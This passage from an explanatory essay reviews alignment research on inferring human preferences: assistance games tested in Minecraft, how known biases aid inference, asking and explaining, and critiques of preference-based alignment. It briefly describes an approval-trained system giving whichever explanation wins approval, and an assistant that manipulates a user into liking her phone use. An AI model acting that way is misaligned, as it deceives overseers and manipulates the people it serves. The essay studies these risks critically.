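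The researchers then compared an assistant trained with this model against two assistants built the way current language models are. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other had the same training, then learned to imitate an experienced player helping someone. In simulation, these two assistants reduced the builder's work from 245 actions to 240 and 241, while the new assistant reduced it to 179. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated the experienced player and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant removed others like them.

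Laidlaw and colleagues left full RLHF out of the comparison because judges would have had to compare single moves, such as a step to the left and a step upwards, which mean little on their own. The assistant trained by imitation had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so it may not have been a strong competitor. The results show that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before, but not that they produce better assistants than RLHF does.

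They also depend on the training program having the plan of every practice house, and nobody has a collection of correct plans for people's health or careers. Real builders were slow and made mistakes, but they could see the goal on the screen and nothing tempted them away from it. The experiment again infers goals from behaviour and again needs a realistic model of a person, but it does not address whether people want what they are building.

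### How a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* that a known bias can even make a person's wants easier to infer than perfect rationality would.

The softmax rule gives a simple example. If someone who never makes mistakes always chooses tea over coffee, we learn that they prefer tea, but not by how much. Someone who follows the softmax rule sometimes chooses coffee, but less often the more they prefer tea, so we can infer how strong the preference is from how often they make that mistake.

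Systematic biases can also reveal preferences. In one of the researchers' driving examples, a rational driver takes the same route whether or not they care about going fast, because it is the best route either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who doesn't stays in lane. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell whether they like speed.

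The researchers also tested eight kinds of irrationality on 20 small, randomly generated problems. Each problem had 64 possible reward functions, and the program used exact inference with the correct model of the simulated person. For seven of the eight kinds, inference was better at the most favourable level of irrationality than with perfect rationality, though extreme irrationality often made it worse. If the program assumed softmax noise instead of the real bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. It did better than with the softmax assumption when it was given the right type of bias and only a rough estimate of its strength.

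If this holds for real people, the models Evans and his co-authors built would be useful even to someone who thought human error was rare, because each error would carry information. The researchers used simulated people because they could not independently check a real person's reward function. An assistant used by one person for years might learn that person's habits well enough to benefit, but it would face the same difficulty.

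### Asking, explaining and learning from data

A capable system has other ways to deal with each of these problems, so none of this shows that researchers should go back to writing planners by hand.

A more capable system can explain what it did. The judge in the installation example is wrong only because the failure is missing from the log. If the system reported the failure, nobody would need to model how the judge interprets an empty log. Lang and colleagues suggest letting judges question the system, or combining a few laborious inspections of everything it did with many quick judgements of what is easy to see.

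A more capable system can also ask people what they want. The 2015 program had to infer from Alice's route whether she wanted the donut, but an assistant walking beside her could ask. It could ask Fred at noon what he would like it to do when he wants cigarettes at midnight. RLHF usually rewards single replies, which gives a system little reason to ask questions, but training can change that. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an assistance game for language models in which one model plays a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another checks at the end of the conversation whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would get more reward by finding out what the user needed than by giving an impressive first answer.

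A more capable system can also learn from data how people behave. In the Minecraft experiment, the builders that relied on assumptions about rational choice predicted people worst, while 18 recordings were enough to train much better ones. Any list of biases that researchers write will be incomplete, since psychologists have probably not discovered them all. Even Lang and Forré, who want an explicit model of the judge, would get its contents from a trained network.

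This argues convincingly against writing the models by hand, but less convincingly that the questions behind them will go away. Explanations help only if they are honest, and a system trained on approval has an incentive to give whichever explanation wins the most approval. Getting a system to reveal what it knows was an unsolved problem when Lang and colleagues wrote. Where people can inspect everything and understand what they see, doing so is probably better than modeling the judge's beliefs, so such models matter most for work that is too long or too difficult to check.

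Asking Fred doesn't settle which of his answers should count, because he may answer differently at noon and at midnight. If the assistant lets his earlier instructions override his later ones, it is already relying on a view about when his answers best reflect what he wants. That view could be a sentence in the assistant's instructions rather than an equation for hyperbolic discounting. It could also be an agreement Fred makes with the assistant in advance, which would at least let him choose the rule.

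As Carla's gambles illustrated, a model that learned from data to predict her choices perfectly still would not show what she wants. In Minecraft, researchers could add planning to imitation because they knew what the builders were trying to build, but Carla's goal is unknown.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Supporters of comparisons and of bias models both assume that an AI system should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but disagree about how to find out what those are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the shared assumption. It argues that preferences are not the ultimate facts about what people value, the foundation of our knowledge about it, or the standard that AI systems should ultimately meet. It disputes the views that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that a system serving many people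 should do the same for their combined preferences.

The paper acknowledges that supporters of these views already know many of the difficulties. People's preferences conflict, change over time, can be antisocial and are hard to infer from behaviour. But the paper argues that researchers cannot really solve these problems as long as they treat preferences as basic.

Suppose Fred wants to quit smoking so that he will live to see his grandchildren grow up. The 2015 model would represent this as a higher utility for not smoking, and a reward model would represent it as a higher score for answers that help him quit. Neither number includes his reason. If someone invented a harmless cigarette, the reason would no longer apply, but a system that had learned only the number would keep discouraging him from smoking. A system should also not satisfy some preferences, such as a wish to humiliate a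 colleague, even if it infers them perfectly.

*Constructive Alignment* makes a related objection. A system can satisfy someone's preferences by changing them, and a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish this from helping. Suppose a woman wants to spend less time on her phone. One assistant helps her do so. Another gradually persuades her that she enjoys using it, then gives her more to look at. She ends up satisfied in both cases. Neither a more accurate reward model nor a model of her biases would reveal the difference unless somebody had decided that her original wish still mattered.

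These arguments count against treating either approach as a complete account of what AI systems should do, but they are weaker reasons to think inference is unnecessary. An assistant that tried to act on Fred's reasons for quitting would still have to learn them from what he says and does, and it could mistake an excuse for a reason.
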